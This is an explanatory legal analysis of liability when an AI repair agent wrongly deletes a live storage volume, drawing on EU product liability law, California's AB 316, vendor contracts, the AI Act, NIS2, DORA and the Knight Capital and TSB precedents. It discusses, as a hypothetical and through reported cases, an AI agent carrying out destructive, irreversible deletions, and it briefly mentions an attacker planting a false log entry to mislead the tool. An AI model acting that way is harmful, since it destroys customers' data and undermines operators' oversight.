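#### Is wrong advice a defective product?

In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product under the 1985 law.

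The new directive also excludes information from its definition of a product. A vendor whose tool only gives advice could argue that "delete this volume" is information, like the newspaper's horseradish column. The customers could answer that the tool produced the recommendation itself, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's words, and that the directive expressly includes AI systems. The customers' argument seems stronger, particularly if the tool also carried out the deletion after the engineer approved it.

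#### Does the engineer's approval protect the vendor?

Approval would probably not give the vendor a complete defence against the individuals. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking foreseeable use into account. Foreseeable use includes reasonable misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. Approving requests without reading them closely is arguably the same kind of misuse. A manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe just by listing its possible faults in a warning.

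The manufacturer of a defective product owes the same compensation even if someone else contributed to the damage. The vendor would therefore owe an individual the same amount if the engineer had been careless, or if an attacker had exploited a weakness in the tool by planting a false log entry. The amount can fall only if the injured person was negligent.

The customers would still have to show that the tool was defective, and one wrong recommendation may not be enough. Every diagnostic tool is sometimes wrong, and a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A court would have to decide how reliable such a tool should be, and whether it should have been able to delete a live volume. The second point may be easier to prove, because the customers could argue that a safe tool would have checked whether the volume was in use, however accurate its diagnosis.

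A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A vendor whose tool acted on the wrong target would have difficulty proving this, because researchers have already published tests of that failure.

#### Getting hold of the evidence

An individual who lost photographs can't see the tool's logs. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company or vendor to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If a defendant refuses, the court has to presume that the product was defective.

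Courts can also lower the standard of proof when a case is too technically complex for the claimant. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can try to disprove it. A full record of what the tool recommended and what the engineer saw could therefore decide the case for either side.

### Can a company blame the AI?

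In a 2024 small-claims case, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger because its website chatbot had given wrong advice about a discount. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

California has since ruled out one version of this argument by statute. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316 and effective from 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the storage case came before a Californian court, the rule would apply to both the vendor and the storage company. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, presents the law as a simple guardrail that will still work as the technology changes.

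The statute removes a defence but does not create a new right to compensation. Customers would still need an ordinary claim, such as negligence or breach of contract. A business that suffered only financial loss would usually have to rely on its contract.

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The storage company could argue that the vendor sold it an unsafe tool, and the vendor could argue that the engineer should have checked the volume. The statute would also not prevent a company from defending itself with the explanation Amazon gave for the Kiro outage, that an engineer's role had the wrong access settings.

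The hardest cases will probably depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. Defendants can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but they may be able to argue, about the same event, that nobody could have foreseen that it would delete a live volume. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban on the first defence narrow but targeted. The second defence weakens with each published case of an agent deleting the wrong thing, since a company that connects such an agent to its storage can hardly claim that the risk was unknown.

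### What the company can recover from the vendor

Suppose the storage company pays the vendor $60,000 a year, and the deletion costs the company $2 million in refunds, staff time and lost business. The company can't claim its own losses under the Product Liability Directive, so it has to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

Cloud providers' standard contracts limit the provider's liability. AWS has long supplied its services "as is", meaning without a general promise that they will work correctly. AWS and Microsoft have both excluded liability for lost profits and generally limited what they owe to about what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under terms like these, the storage company would recover at most $60,000, or 3% of its loss.

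AWS's terms for AI services have also made customers responsible for decisions and actions based on the output, and advised them to check its accuracy. Under such terms, the engineer's approval would count against the storage company in a dispute, even though reviewers often miss wrong proposals.

Vendors often revise their online terms, and a tool may come with additional terms, so a buyer needs to keep a copy of the version that applied when the damage happened. Large customers can negotiate, and the storage company might ask for a higher cap on the vendor's liability for deleted data, a promise that the tool will not delete anything without a recoverable copy, and access to the tool's records after an incident. A small company will probably have to accept the standard terms or choose another tool.

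National law can override some caps. Many legal systems do not let a firm exclude liability for deliberate harm, and some extend this to gross negligence. It would be hard to show that an ordinary wrong diagnosis was either. The storage company would have a better case if the vendor knew its tool confused live volumes with old copies and kept selling it without a warning.

A contract between the two firms can't reduce what either owes an individual under the European Union's product liability rules, but it can settle which firm finally pays. A manufacturer that builds a small software maker's software into its product may agree not to recover the cost of a defect from that software maker. If the storage company signed such an agreement, it could compensate the individuals and have no claim against the vendor.

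### What regulators can demand

Regulators can investigate the storage company, order it to change its practices or fine it, but this does not by itself compensate anybody. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help people claim damages for harm from AI, but dropped them in 2025.

#### When the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The AI Act has strict rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, here the vendor, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

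Article 26 requires the deployer, here the storage company, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The company must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An engineer who approves repairs at night without enough information or the power to refuse would not meet that standard.

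These duties would probably not apply to the storage company's tool. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrows safety functions to those the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended only for automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation do not perform a safety function.

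A component can also qualify if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. A repair agent that could switch off the cooling in a data centre might qualify on this ground. An agent that can only roll back a web application probably would not, unless something like a hospital depended on it.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes an even narrower test. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

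The Commission's examples, as McCann FitzGerald summarises them, show roughly where monitoring tools stand:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes |
| Managing trouble tickets for digital infrastructure | No |
| Optimising a network or predicting its load | No |
| Detecting anomalies in critical functions of an electricity grid, such as load distribution | Yes |
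| Monitoring an energy network only for cyberattacks | No |

The same kind of anomaly detection can be high-risk on a power grid and unregulated on a web service. None of the examples is an agent that repairs software in a data centre, and the closest is network optimisation. This suggests that most AI SRE tools are outside the high-risk category.

That conclusion is provisional. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission published the draft in May, before the July amendments changed the definition, and does not appear to have published a final version.

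The start date for this category's duties has also moved, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by the time of the update.

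A tool that is on the market before 2 December 2027 remains exempt until its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. An exempt tool that could only give advice might lose its exemption if the vendor gives it the power to act.

Every company that uses AI at work, including the storage company, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use the tool sensibly, whatever the system's risk class. The July amendments removed the requirement to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. Training engineers on how the tool fails would be a reasonable way to comply, though this engineer could not have learned from training alone that the volume was live.

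#### Duties of senior management

Two other EU laws matter more for the storage company's managers because they apply to digital systems whether or not AI is involved. NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022, covers many cloud providers and other important services. An incident under NIS2 can be any event that compromises the availability of data or services, not only an attack.

Under NIS2, a company's management must approve and oversee its measures for controlling cybersecurity risks, including backups, disaster recovery and supplier security. Managers must also take training, and member states must make it possible to hold them liable for breaches. The company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours.

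After the deletion, a regulator could therefore ask why one approval was enough to destroy customers' only copy of their files. Saying that the vendor's tool recommended it would not answer that question. But not every wrong repair is a breach of NIS2. A company that had tested its backups, limited the tool's access and reported promptly could have complied and still lost data.

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, sets similar but more detailed rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. A firm's management is ultimately responsible for its technology risks, and the firm remains responsible for compliance when it buys services from outside. It must also record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to its systems in a controlled way.

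This last requirement is a problem for bounded automatic action, where nobody approves the individual repair. A bank could argue that it approved a class of repairs in advance, such as restarting a particular program. That argument seems reasonable for a repair the bank has tested many times, but much weaker for an agent that can devise a new repair for each incident.

Under DORA, the contract must also require the supplier to help the bank during an incident connected with its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. But DORA does not set a minimum for the supplier's liability, so a bank could receive prompt help and still be unable to recover most of its loss.

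#### Guidance for physical systems

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also warn against relying on language models for safety decisions.

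The guidance is not law and does not cover a file-storage service, but it could still influence a court. If a water company let an agent adjust its pumps without a safe fallback, a claimant could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

### Two precedents from ordinary automation

Regulators have punished failures of automated systems for years. Two of their cases resemble the storage company's problem, although neither involved AI.

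Knight Capital was an American stockbroking firm that sent orders to the market automatically. On 1 August 2012 it used new trading software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders triggered old code that Knight no longer used, and the server kept buying and selling shares without registering that it had already filled the orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and eventually lost over $460 million.

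Knight's attempted repair made the failure worse. Its staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers as well. An AI tool could easily recommend the same rollback. Knight's systems had also sent 97 internal emails that referred to the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

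In October 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Knight $12 million. It found that the firm lacked adequate controls to stop faulty orders, including controls on how it released software and responded to incidents. The SEC did not need to show that anyone meant to cause harm.

The case shows that a regulator can hold a firm responsible for weak safeguards around its automation without tracing the failure to one person's bad decision. It is a weaker guide to who pays when a vendor's AI is wrong, because Knight wrote and ran its own software and had no vendor to share the blame. The SEC also applied a rule specific to brokers with direct market access, which has no equivalent for file-storage companies, and it settled the case without a trial.

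In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform that its supplier SABIS, a company in the same banking group, had built and would operate. The platform failed, many customers could not use their accounts, and normal service did not fully return until December. In 2022 two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million.

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the risks of depending on SABIS. He had relied on SABIS's assurances that it was ready without making sure TSB examined them closely enough.

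An executive who accepts a vendor's accuracy figures without testing the tool on the company's own faults would make a similar mistake. The comparison has limits, because Abarca had months to question SABIS before one planned change, while an on-call engineer may have six minutes to question a recommendation. The fine also depended on British rules that give senior bank managers personal duties. An ordinary engineer who approves a wrong repair is not a senior manager, and most companies that use these tools are not banks.
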